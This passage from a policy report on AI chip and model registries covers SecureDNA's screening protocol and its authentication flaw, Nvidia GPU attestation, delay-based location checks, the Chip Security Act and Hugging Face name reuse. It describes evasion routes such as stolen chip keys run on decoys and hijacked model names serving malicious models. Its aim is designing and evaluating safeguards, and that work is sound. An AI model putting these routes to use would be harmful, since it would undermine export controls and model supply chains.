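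Open storage is even more dangerous if strangers can write to it. The security company TrendAI found 8,817 container registries, which store packaged software, that were supposedly private but required no login. Anyone could upload to 6,259 of them. Trend Micro counted 1,453 AI models in the open registries, so strangers could have replaced some of them with altered versions. The date of the scan is uncertain, and the numbers may have changed a good deal since. There is even less evidence about MLflow, a program companies use to keep internal registries of their own models. Bitsight's *Lfprojects Mlflow Global Footprint* lists about 1,300 sightings on the internet, but a visible server may still require a login.

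A national registry's professional staff are unlikely to leave it without a login, but exposed model servers would still weaken its checks. A stranger who uses someone else's open Ollama server runs models on the owner's chips, under the owner's licence. The registry would receive a valid signature from a licensed chip and attribute the run to the owner. Mutual TLS would not prevent this, because it can identify only the machine that sends the request, not the person using it.

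### How SecureDNA screens an order

SecureDNA is a working system that resembles a registry check. Laboratories that make DNA to order, known as synthesizers, use it to check each order against a central database of hazardous sequences before filling it. The SecureDNA Foundation launched the system in late 2022. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, a paper by Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues for a security conference in February 2026, describes how the system works and examines its weaknesses.

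The Foundation maintains three hierarchies of certificates, each with its own trust anchor. The manufacturer hierarchy identifies synthesizers, the infrastructure hierarchy identifies SecureDNA's servers, and the exemption hierarchy identifies customers who may order certain hazardous sequences, for instance because they study them. A biosafety officer gives such a customer a signed token that lists the permitted sequences, and the customer must also enter a one-time code from a physical device. Because the hierarchies are separate, nobody can use a synthesizer's certificate to pose as a server or claim an exemption. A model registry could divide its certificates in the same way among chips, registry servers and holders of special permissions, such as a laboratory that needs to test a withdrawn model.

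SecureDNA tries to keep both the orders and the database secret, because orders can reveal a company's research and the database is a catalogue of dangerous DNA. Ordinary digests would not protect either, because some sequences in the database are as short as 60 bits. Anyone who saw the digest of a short sequence could compute the digests of likely candidates until one matched.

SecureDNA therefore uses a digest that nobody can compute without a secret key *k*. It turns a sequence *s* into a number *M*(*s*) and raises that number to the power *k*:

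*f*(*s*) = *M*(*s*)^*k*.

The database holds only these keyed digests. To look up an order, the synthesizer needs the order's keyed digest, but the keyservers hold the key. To get the digest without showing them the order, the synthesizer picks a random number *β* and sends them the blinded value *M*(*s*)^*β*. They raise this to the power *k* and return *M*(*s*)^(*βk*). The synthesizer then removes *β*, which leaves *M*(*s*)^*k*, and sends that to the database. Cryptographers call this an oblivious lookup because the keyservers apply the key without learning what the order is.

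A small example shows that the steps cancel out. Every result is the remainder after division by 23. Let *M*(*s*) be 3, *β* be 4 and *k* be 5. The synthesizer computes 3^4 = 81 and sends the remainder, 12. The keyservers compute 12^5 and return the remainder, 18. With these numbers, raising to the third power reverses raising to the fourth, so the synthesizer computes 18^3 and gets 13. This is the keyed digest, the remainder of 3^5. The keyservers received only 12, which could have come from a different sequence and a different *β*. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody can work backwards to the key.

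SecureDNA divides *k* among its keyservers by Shamir secret sharing, so no single server holds all of it. The key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each server receives a different point on the curve. If the curve is a straight line, any two points are enough to find the key. For example, if the line is 5 + *x*, the key is 5, and three servers would receive the shares 6, 7 and 8. The first two give the key as 2 × 6 − 7 = 5. Each server applies its own share to the blinded number and the synthesizer combines the results, so the servers never pool their shares. A thief who breaks into one server therefore can't compute keyed digests. A registry could protect its signing keys in a similar way. In the version of SecureDNA that Sherman and colleagues reviewed, however, the Foundation generated the whole key in one place before dividing it. The SecureDNA team said a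 future update would change this.

Someone who could send unlimited queries could still map the database by guessing sequences and noting which ones matched. SecureDNA's keyservers and database therefore count the sequences each synthesizer has submitted in the past 24 hours and check the total against a limit. But the synthesizer creates its own login token, writes the limit into it, and can make any number of tokens. The SecureDNA team did not consider this a vulnerability, because it also enforces limits at the servers and watches for unusual activity. A registry could avoid the problem by storing the limit in its own records and applying it to each licensed owner, however many tokens the owner has.

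### The missing binding

Before a synthesizer sends a query, it and the server are supposed to prove their identities to each other. SecureDNA uses ordinary TLS, which authenticates only the server, and adds its own protocol, SCEP. In SCEP, the two sides exchange nonces and tokens, and each signs a digest of some of these values. The server also issues a secret value, called a cookie, that the synthesizer must include in later requests.

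SecureDNA's documentation did not describe the protocol in enough detail to analyse, so Sherman and colleagues reconstructed it from the source code of version 1.0.8 and the network traffic of a working copy. They wrote a formal model of it for the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a tool developed by the research organisation MITRE. The tool assumes that nobody can break the cryptography, but that an attacker controls every message on the network and may also take part as an ordinary user. It searches for every essentially different way the protocol could run. If a security goal holds in all of them, it holds for the model, and a single exception disproves it. The method can find flaws in the protocol's logic but not mistakes in the code.

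Sherman and colleagues set the same two goals for the synthesizer and the server: the cookie should stay secret, and the two parties should agree on their identities and on which nonces and cookie they are using. The protocol met both goals from the synthesizer's side but neither from the server's, so it authenticated only the server, although it was meant to authenticate both parties.

The cause was that the synthesizer's signature left out some of the context. The synthesizer signed a digest *H* of its own nonce *n*₁, the server's nonce *n*₂ and its own token *T*₁:

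Sign(*sk*, *H*(*n*₁, *n*₂, *T*₁)).

This signature does not specify which server it is for. If a synthesizer connected to a corrupt keyserver, that keyserver could pose as the synthesizer to other servers and use up the synthesizer's query allowance. The honest servers would attribute those queries to the synthesizer. A well-known login protocol published in 1978 had a similar flaw, which nobody noticed until a researcher found it with an analysis tool in 1995.

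The repair adds the cookie *ω* and the server's token *T*₂ to what the synthesizer signs:

Sign(*sk*, *H*(*n*₁, *n*₂, *ω*, *T*₁, *T*₂)).

The server's signature covers the same five values. When Sherman and colleagues ran the analysis again, both goals held for both sides. The change took about five lines of code and no extra cryptographic operations, and SecureDNA adopted it in version 1.1.0. Mutual TLS would also have avoided the flaw, because the client's signature in that protocol covers the server's certificate. The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that it had avoided the standard certificate format because the format is complex, has limited support in the team's programming language, and doesn't support trust anchors that several parties control jointly.

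A related weakness was that the database's answers were not tied to the queries, so the synthesizer relied on TLS to match them. If a synthesizer could reconnect with the same TLS keys, an attacker might swap two answers, and the synthesizer could then make a hazardous sequence or refuse a harmless one. SecureDNA's software doesn't allow such reconnections, so the swap was not possible in practice, but a later change could have made it possible without anyone noticing. Version 1.1.0 adds an optional mode that lets laboratories prove they screened an order. In this mode, the synthesizer sends a digest of its query, and the database signs the digest together with its answer. Sherman and colleagues had not studied the mode, but they expect that it would also tie answers to queries if implemented properly.

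### Prevention or monitoring

Sherman and colleagues rate the risk from both weaknesses as low. A corrupt keyserver could do harm in simpler ways, such as giving wrong answers, and the attacker would first have to get synthesizers to connect to it. They object mainly that SecureDNA relied on other defences to make up for a protocol that was easy to fix.

Sherman and colleagues report that the SecureDNA team replied that the system relies heavily on detecting abuse and responding to it. Unpublished software alerts the team to unusual activity, and the team can then revoke tokens, certificates or whole certificate chains. The team says this monitoring would have identified the offending server. Sherman and colleagues answer that monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years, and that outsiders cannot check unpublished software for errors.

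A model registry would need monitoring too, because a signature made with a stolen key still looks valid. But monitoring works much better if the records name the right party, which the original SCEP could not guarantee. The five-line repair would be worth making even if the monitoring were excellent, because without it a regulator could suspend an innocent chip owner over requests that somebody else had sent, cutting off its computing power.

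The two teams also disagreed about how much the secrecy of the database matters. The SecureDNA team said it matters little except for the few newly discovered hazards, because public documents already describe most known ones. Sherman and colleagues considered secrecy important, partly because the database also contains selected variants of known hazards, and someone who knew which variants it contained could order a different one. They added that much simpler designs would be possible if the database didn't have to be secret. Model registries often don't need to keep their contents secret.

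### What a query gives away

The logs of the live exchange described in the previous section would show which models each company runs, how many chips it assigns to each one, and when it starts running something new. This information would be valuable to a developer's rivals and to a foreign intelligence service that broke into the registry. Sending a digest instead of a name hides little, because the registry can compute the digest of every model available for download and look for a match.

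Oblivious lookup would protect privacy less for AI models than it does for DNA orders. In DNA screening, the database's operator receives a keyed digest of the order and can see whether it matches a stored one. Nearly all DNA orders are harmless and match nothing, so the operator doesn't learn what they contain. But if a registry lists approved models, every lawful request produces a match, and whoever built the list can tell which model was requested. The method would protect ordinary users only if the registry listed forbidden models instead. Even then, a model would produce the same keyed digest until the registry changed its key, so the registry's operator could tell that two companies were running the same unlisted model.

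SecureDNA's blinding doesn't hide who is asking. To enforce its rate limits, SecureDNA records the time and size of each synthesizer's requests. A registry that kept similar records could follow the growth of a company's AI service without knowing which model it ran.

### Giving every chip the whole list

If the list doesn't have to be secret, the registry can send it to every data centre and let the chips look up models there. A SHA-256 digest takes up 32 bytes, so a list of two million public models would need

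2,000,000 × 32 bytes = 64 MB.

By comparison, the model that Xu and colleagues found most often on open Ollama servers, a very small one, takes up 271 MB. Later updates could contain only the changes. If developers registered 5,000 new models in a day, their digests would add 160 KB. A program can find a digest in a sorted list of two million entries, or confirm that it is missing, in about 21 steps.

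The chip doesn't have to store the list. The registry can build a hash tree by combining the digests in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single digest remains, which it signs. The host computer keeps the list and gives the chip the entry it needs, along with 21 other digests (672 bytes). The chip recomputes the final digest from the entry and those 21, and if the host invented the entry, the result won't match the signed digest.

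A registry could reduce the list to 16 MB by storing only the first 8 bytes of each digest, but this would be safe enough only for a list of forbidden models. The chance that a harmless model matched one of the two million entries by accident would be about one in nine trillion. If the list were of approved models, an operator could keep making trivial changes to a forbidden model until its shortened digest matched an approved one. This would take about nine trillion attempts on average, which is within reach of modern hardware, whereas matching a full digest is not.

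A local list keeps the registry from finding out which models anyone runs, but a withdrawal reaches a chip only when the chip receives a new list. The combined design from the previous section removes most of this delay. An online server confirms which list is current, and a chip with an older list must get the new one before it runs anything. The request identifies the chip and when it is asking, but not a model.

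| Method | What the registry can see | When a chip can learn of a withdrawal | Who can see the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live request for each model | Chip, model and time | At its next request | Only the registry |
| Oblivious lookup | Chip and time, and the model if it is on the list | At its next request | Only the registry |
| Local list | Who downloads the list, and when | At its next download | Everyone |
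| Local list with a live check that it is current | Chip and time | At its next check | Everyone |

Publishing the list reveals little about models that anyone can already download, because their digests are effectively public. A list of withdrawn models is more sensitive, because it shows people looking for a dangerous model which ones the regulator is worried about. A list of approved models has the same problem to a lesser degree, since anyone can compare today's list with yesterday's and see which models have been removed.

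Unreleased models need different treatment, because a new entry on the common list would tell competitors that some developer had registered a model. If the weights later leaked, anyone who had them could also use the entry to confirm that they were genuine. The digest in the entry wouldn't reveal the weights themselves, because a model's file, unlike a short piece of DNA, is far too large to guess. The registry could leave unreleased models off the common list and send the developer a separate signed approval to keep in its own data centres.

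Without a log of requests, the regulator also can't count how many chips run a given model or notice that a supposedly small research model has spread to thousands of machines. If it needs that information, it could require owners of many chips to report totals from time to time, which would reveal much less than a record of every run.

A common list gives every chip the same answer, so it can't express a rule such as "this company may run this model, but that company may not". Such rules need an approval that names both the chip and the model. Most rules don't have to combine the two. The registry can license chips without being told what they run, and publish a list of approved models without being told who runs them. Each chip then checks its own licence and the model list, so the registry doesn't have to be told which company is running which model.

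## How can a chip prove its identity, its state and its location?

A registry that licenses individual chips needs attestation, because an operator could copy an ordinary private key from a disk to any number of computers. Attestation ties the key to one chip and adds a signed report of the firmware running on it. Nvidia introduced attestation for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, as part of confidential computing. This feature lets customers run code in a rented data centre without the centre's staff being able to read it.

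### How an Nvidia GPU identifies itself

Nvidia has published few detailed specifications of the system. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how it works from patents, talks, documentation and experiments on H100s.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses in the chip that only a security processor can read, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Whenever the chip starts, permanent boot code loads and authenticates the first piece of firmware and measures certain security fuses. The chip derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from these measurements. It uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, then signs its reports with the attestation key.

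The program that judges the chip is called the verifier. It starts by generating a nonce, according to the outline in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a question on Nvidia's developer forum. It then does the following:

1. It collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the authority that provisioned the chip, to the chip's model line and to Nvidia's root authority.

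2. It replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own. Otherwise an altered driver could supply a complete false chain that ended in a root of the attacker's making.

3. It verifies the signatures in the chain and asks Nvidia whether any of the certificates has been revoked.

4. It requests the attestation report and verifies the signature. The report has 64 records, each with the digest of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the GPU's start-up firmware.

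5. It fetches the digests that Nvidia has published for those versions, checks Nvidia's signature on them, and compares them with the digests in the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state.

If every step succeeds, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state.

The last comparison lets the verifier detect old firmware with known security holes. The chip refuses firmware that Nvidia has not signed, but these old versions still have valid signatures, so the verifier can detect them only by finding out which version is running. A registry could use the same comparison to require firmware that performs the registry check. The comparison can't rule out undiscovered flaws in the approved firmware. It also covers only the GPU's firmware, driver and settings, so a GPU running a forbidden model could pass.

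### The services behind the check

Three online services from Nvidia support this process, and together they are the closest existing equivalent to a compute registry. The Remote Attestation Service receives a GPU's evidence and performs the checks for the user. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Service supplies the reference digests. The OCSP Service reports whether Nvidia has revoked a chip's identity certificate, using the protocol described earlier for web certificates.

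The RIM Service is much like a public list of approved software. An IETF wiki shows example entries for particular GPU drivers and start-up firmware, and for network cards and switches. Anyone running a verifier can look up an entry by its identifier. A model registry could publish its approvals in the same form, but it would have to judge whether each model is dangerous, which Nvidia doesn't have to do when it computes the digest of its own driver.

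None of the three services is designed to record who owns a chip, where it is or what its owner may do with it. They also work in the opposite direction from a registry check, because the customer's software requests information about the chip and determines how to use it. If Nvidia has revoked a certificate, validation fails, and Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. That advice is sensible for customers who want to protect their data, but an operator who wanted to keep using the chip could ignore it.

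Other details would need to change before a regulator could rely on the services. Nonces are optional in the OCSP Service, and the sample query in Nvidia's *API Documentation* leaves the nonce out. Nvidia's own verifier may well include one, but a registry should require one to prevent the replays described earlier.

The services also depend on one company, Nvidia. Intel offers a local verifier that customers can use instead of Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, but Intel still relies on Nvidia for the reference digests. An isolated data centre would have to bring in those digests, and fresh certificate statuses, another way. In 2025, Nvidia announced that from 15 August the services, until then open to anyone, would require an access key linked to an account. Accounts make abuse easier to stop, but they also let Nvidia link each request to a customer.

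Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool combines attestation with an inventory. The operator installs a small program on each server, which collects signed evidence from the GPUs and sends it to the Remote Attestation Service. The service returns a pass or a fail, and the operator sees the result on a dashboard. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand. The tool can monitor Hopper chips but can attest only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Its inventory of the Hopper H100s and H200s already in use therefore relies on what the operator's server reports.

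Operators originally did not have to use the tool, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline. Nvidia has since added commercial pressure. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to chips. The wider requirement for overseas cloud providers followed. Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalty for operators who don't comply.

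### What outsiders have found

Gu and colleagues could study only part of the system directly. The driver's kernel module is open source, so they modified it to record what passed between the computer and the GPU. They also tried to read 16 MB of the GPU's control registers, 4 bytes at a time, as a dishonest administrator might. On a GPU in confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, which suggests the chip's firewall was working, but 1,042 still returned data. Nvidia has not said what those registers do.

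Gu and colleagues also found that the GPU and driver encrypt the contents of their messages but not the headers, from which an administrator could sometimes infer the type of command. Among 4,394 recorded memory transfers, the largest took noticeably longer, so timing could reveal something about a transfer's size. The researchers reported all this to Nvidia.

These leaks matter more to a customer with secret data than to a registry. None of them gave the researchers a way to forge an attestation report. That is only weak evidence that forgery is impossible, because the researchers had to reconstruct the chip's side of attestation from documents that partly disagree. Nvidia's patents and a company presentation identify different security processors as the source of the report. A regulator relying on attestation would need access to the chip designs, which these researchers did not have.

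The driver and GPU set up their encrypted connection with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets the parts of a computer authenticate one another. In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024) modelled version 1.2 of the standard in Tamarin, a tool similar to the one that exposed SecureDNA's missing binding. They found that an attacker could combine messages from different SPDM modes to defeat authentication in the mode that relies on a secret shared in advance. They demonstrated the attack on the standard's reference software, then designed a repair and proved that it worked in their model. The standard's developers adopted the repair. The flaw may never have affected Nvidia's GPUs, which negotiate a new key for each session according to Gu and colleagues. But it shows the risk of testing each mode of a registry protocol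 only in isolation, for instance if a chip has one mode for live checks and another for offline licences.

Attestation is also harder for large models because they run on many GPUs at once. When Gu and colleagues did their study, Nvidia had disabled confidential mode for groups of Hopper GPUs. By June 2026 Nvidia was working on attestation for whole racks, and a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described the problem of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. If a registry checked only one GPU in a rack, it would have no evidence about the other chips sharing the work.

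### When a key leaves the chip

All of this assumes that the keys stay inside the hardware, which Nvidia does not promise if an attacker has the machine. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack among the things that confidential computing doesn't protect against, along with a compromised attestation administrator and side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use and the like. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's design excludes attacks that open the chip's package from the threats it covers because they are considered highly impractical. A cloud customer may reasonably accept that, but a government trying to stop a well-funded smuggler has to assume that the smuggler owns the chip and can take it to a laboratory.

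Tee and Happel (2026) argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with specialised laboratory equipment might be able to extract a GPU's keys. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers used inexpensive equipment to recover attestation keys from the main processors on which Nvidia's confidential computing relies. They could then present unprotected machines as protected ones. The keys did not come from the GPUs, so a registry that itself verified the GPU's signature would still have had some protection.

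Someone who steals a chip's key can sign anything the chip could. The thief can write a program that receives a nonce, makes up a report with the right digests, and signs it. The nonce is fresh and the certificates lead back to Nvidia, so the verifier accepts the report. Meanwhile, the real chip can run altered firmware in another country. Either of the chip's two keys is enough, because the attestation key signs reports directly and the identity key can be used to certify a new attestation key that the thief controls. The chip derives its attestation key from measurements of fuses set at manufacture, so a firmware update might not replace a stolen one.

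Because each chip has its own key, extracting one key compromises only one chip. A laboratory that needed a week per chip would take about 190 years to extract the keys of 10,000 chips. A much faster method would remove this protection, as would using a single key for a whole product line.

Revocation limits the damage further, but only after somebody notices that the key has been extracted. Nvidia or the registry then marks the chip's certificate as revoked, and every verifier that checks the certificate's status rejects the key. If a thief gives copies of one key to hundreds of unlicensed machines, the registry may receive requests that use the key from two cities at once, or far more requests than one chip could make. A smuggler who extracts a key to hide one missing chip is harder to catch, because only the imitation contacts the registry, and it does so at the expected times and from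 the expected place. Detecting the imitation may take an inspector to look for the chip at the data centre.

If the registry revokes a key by mistake, or because a thief copied it from an honest owner's chip, the owner loses a working chip. Nvidia cannot give the chip a new identity key, because the old one is burned into fuses. The registry would therefore need a way to replace or re-enrol the chip after an inspection.

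### Measuring distance by delay

Many export rules depend on a chip's location, which attestation doesn't show. Satellite positioning is a poor solution because the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and an operator can imitate them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. A computer's internet address is also easy to disguise. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that measuring signal delay was the most promising approach.

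In a delay check, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and returns it, and the landmark stops the clock when the answer arrives. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2,

where *T* is the measured time, *p* is the least time that the chip needs to compute its answer, and *v* is the speed of the signal. If *p* is zero, a round trip of 10 milliseconds (ms) puts the chip within

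300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km.

Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. Relying on the lower limit is risky if the operator might use a radio or satellite link for part of the route, since radio waves travel through air at almost the full speed of light.

The operator can delay a chip's answer but can't make it arrive early, so they can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence that the key is close to the landmark. A slow answer shows very little, because network congestion can cause the same delay as distance.

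Suppose a company has registered a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, about 25 km from a landmark in Singapore. The regulator worries that the chip is now in Guangzhou, China, about 2,600 km away. The regulator accepts answers that arrive within 10 ms. The table leaves out computing time and assumes the fastest possible signal.

| Situation | Shortest possible round trip | Result |
|---|---|---|
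| The chip is in Johor | 0.2 ms | Passes |
| The chip is in Johor, but the network adds 40 ms | 40.2 ms | Fails, although the chip is where it should be |
| The chip is in Guangzhou and answers directly | 17 ms | Fails |
| The chip is in Guangzhou and a computer in Johor relays the messages | 17 ms | Fails |
| The chip is in Guangzhou, and a decoy in Johor holds its stolen key | 0.2 ms | Passes |

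A relay fails because the nonce still has to travel to the key and back. The decoy passes because the key itself is in Johor, and adding landmarks wouldn't help.

More landmarks narrow down the location of an honest chip. An answer from Jakarta could also reach Singapore within 10 ms, so one landmark would not show that the chip is in Malaysia. The response time to each landmark places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation describes systems that use a dozen or more landmarks. Ruling out a distant country is much easier than proving which side of a border a chip is on. Hanoi is roughly 135 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need to receive an answer within about 0.9 ms to rule out China.

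At that scale, computing time matters. If a chip takes 5 ms to sign the nonce and the landmark doesn't account for that time, the distance limit grows by 750 km. If the landmark subtracts 5 ms and the operator finds a way to sign in 2 ms, the chip could be 450 km farther away than the calculation allows. A manufacturer would need to measure the shortest signing time and make it hard to reduce.

Nvidia has built a version of this check. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an optional software update that uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions and the delay in communicating with servers run by Nvidia. Public accounts don't give its accuracy or describe how it has performed against an operator trying to cheat. According to Infobae, which relays MIT Technology Review, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research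 centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signal-based checks were cheaper than alternatives such as inspections. Signal-based checks need no travel and little staff time, but inspectors can discover that a decoy has replaced a missing chip.

### Fingerprints in place of keys

Tee and Happel propose to defeat the decoy by identifying the chip from its physical quirks instead of a key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between any two GPUs of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used such differences to tell otherwise identical devices apart through a web browser, and warned that websites could track people this way.

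Tee and Happel's method fingerprints a GPU by running a program on all of its processing units at once. One thread in each unit tries to read and increase a shared counter, and the program records the order in which the threads succeed over many rounds. This order varies from chip to chip. A number, the seed, determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds, time the answer and compare the fingerprint with the record. It would use each seed only once, like a nonce.

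Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. They used eight of every ten runs as the factory record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run matched correctly 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they identified the chip every time (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

The test is encouraging, but it covered far fewer chips than a registry would. That interval allows an error rate of 1%, at which daily checks on 100,000 chips would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. Tee and Happel expect that telling more chips apart would require recording more fingerprints. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, ageing or changes in temperature, or that an adversary couldn't simulate a chip well enough to answer in time.

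Each run of the program takes about 2.9 seconds, which makes it hard to measure distance. An operator who made the program 1% faster, for instance by raising the chip's clock speed, would gain 29 ms, enough to hide about 4,300 km at the speed of light. Tee and Happel acknowledge the risk of optimisation in general terms. Unless the running time becomes much shorter or more predictable, the fingerprint would need a separate, faster test for location, which the operator might answer with a different machine.

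A registry of fingerprints would also have to keep its contents secret, because it stores the correct answers to future questions. Anyone who stole them could build a decoy for every chip on the list. Ordinary attestation doesn't have this problem because its registry stores public keys, which are useless to a thief. The factory would also have to run each chip for almost 12 hours to prepare answers for one new seed a day over five years, assuming eight runs per seed as in the experiment.

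A fingerprint could supplement attestation but not replace it, because it can't show what firmware the chip is running or sign a request. A registry might check signatures daily and fingerprints at random, so a smuggler would have to defeat both.

### What a location leaves out

Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import advanced chips. If a Chinese developer rents H200s in Malaysia, the chips stay at their registered locations. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, similarly points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

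To find out who is using a chip, governments need customer records, such as those the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule requires exporters to collect. The AI Overwatch Act, a separate bill before Congress, would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. A compute registry could record who rents large amounts of computing power, but no signal from a chip can confirm that the named customer is the real one.

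### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, this version required "chip security mechanisms" before export, such as regular check-ins with a server, and exporters had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

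The bill became looser as it moved through Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version does not force manufacturers to install location tracking, and that existing security practices can count as a security mechanism. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised movements and changes of user, and could waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness. Infobae lists inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chip as acceptable ways to establish a chip's location. These methods differ greatly in security, since a smuggler who forges shipping papers can also sign a false statement.

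In early December 2026 the Act was not yet law, but the annual defence bill due to carry it has passed every year for half a century. People familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the Act had changed very little. Asianet Newsable reports that the March version directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft. Later proposals for licensed chips could build on that official study.

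Supporters point to the failure of paper controls. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Supporters also say the technology is ready. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund cites working prototypes on H100s and notes that chips already report their temperature and power use. It calls the trade associations' demand for validation at global scale a Catch-22, since nobody could validate the system at that scale without first deploying it.

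The semiconductor industry's association, which includes Nvidia, told Congress in March that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Infobae notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia later decided to require Fleet Intelligence abroad, which makes it hard to argue that tracking cooperative customers is infeasible. The decision doesn't show whether the tool would work against customers who cheat.

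Hoefer makes three objections to the original May 2025 version of the bill. The first is that operators can route location signals through proxies. This works against methods based on internet addresses, but a proxy makes a delay check fail, as in the table above. The second is that tracking would create a new target for attackers. A database showing where a country keeps its AI chips would interest a foreign military, and China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Storing only whether each chip passed its check, not its coordinates, could reduce that risk. The third concerns air-gapped data centres, but these could use on-site audits, which the CAIS Action Fund says the bill allows.

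His third objection, that honest companies would bear the cost while smugglers evaded the system, is harder to dismiss. Smugglers don't need a stolen key if they can disconnect the chip. The regulator would then know that the chip had stopped reporting, which is more than it knows today, and could refuse to approve further sales to the buyer, but the chip would still run in its new location. To prevent that, the chip would have to stop working unless the regulator renewed its licence, and the regulator would have to renew it only after a successful location check.

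## How can the check tell which model is being loaded?

A chip's licence contains no information about the model the chip runs, so a check that enforces rules about models has to identify the weights themselves. The driver in the "Atlas 2" example identifies the model by its name, but names are poor evidence even when nobody is trying to deceive a regulator.

### Names that change hands

On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, a model's name consists of its author's account name and a title, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1. A lot of software downloads models by these names. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the same account name and upload a different model under the old title.

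Transfers of ownership make this harder to notice. When a company takes over a model, Hugging Face forwards requests from the old name to the new one, so users don't have to change their software. If the previous owner then deletes its account and a stranger registers its old name, the forwarding stops and users receive the stranger's model.

Saraf and Balassiano work for Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They tested the problem on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two commercial platforms that offer Hugging Face models. On each platform they found models whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a replacement model containing code that gave them access to the machine running it. Both platforms deployed the replacement. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects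 that relied on names anyone could claim.

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano say they also discussed the issue with Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no comparable change at either company, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

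An attacker can also choose a similar name. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes accounts on Hugging Face that imitate well-known organisations. In the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says several accounts offer Llama models, but only one belongs to Meta, Llama's developer. Security researchers run the others to show that an account's name doesn't prove who runs it.

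A registry check also has to deal with operators who want the wrong model to run and can rename a file on their own disk in seconds. Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to request an exact version of a model by its commit identifier, which the hub's software computes from the stored contents. A registry can similarly approve models by digest and use names only as labels for human readers.

### Signed lists of files

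A model usually comes as a folder. It contains the weights, which may fill dozens of files, along with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. Editing the configuration or the tokenizer can change the model's behaviour without changing the weights, so a registry needs a digest that covers the whole folder.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), provides one way to identify a model. A program computes the digest of every file and writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). The developer signs the manifest. To check a copy, the recipient recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and verifies the signature. Developers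 can sign with their own keys, a company certificate or Sigstore, which links the signature to an identity such as an email address so that they don't have to guard a key for years.

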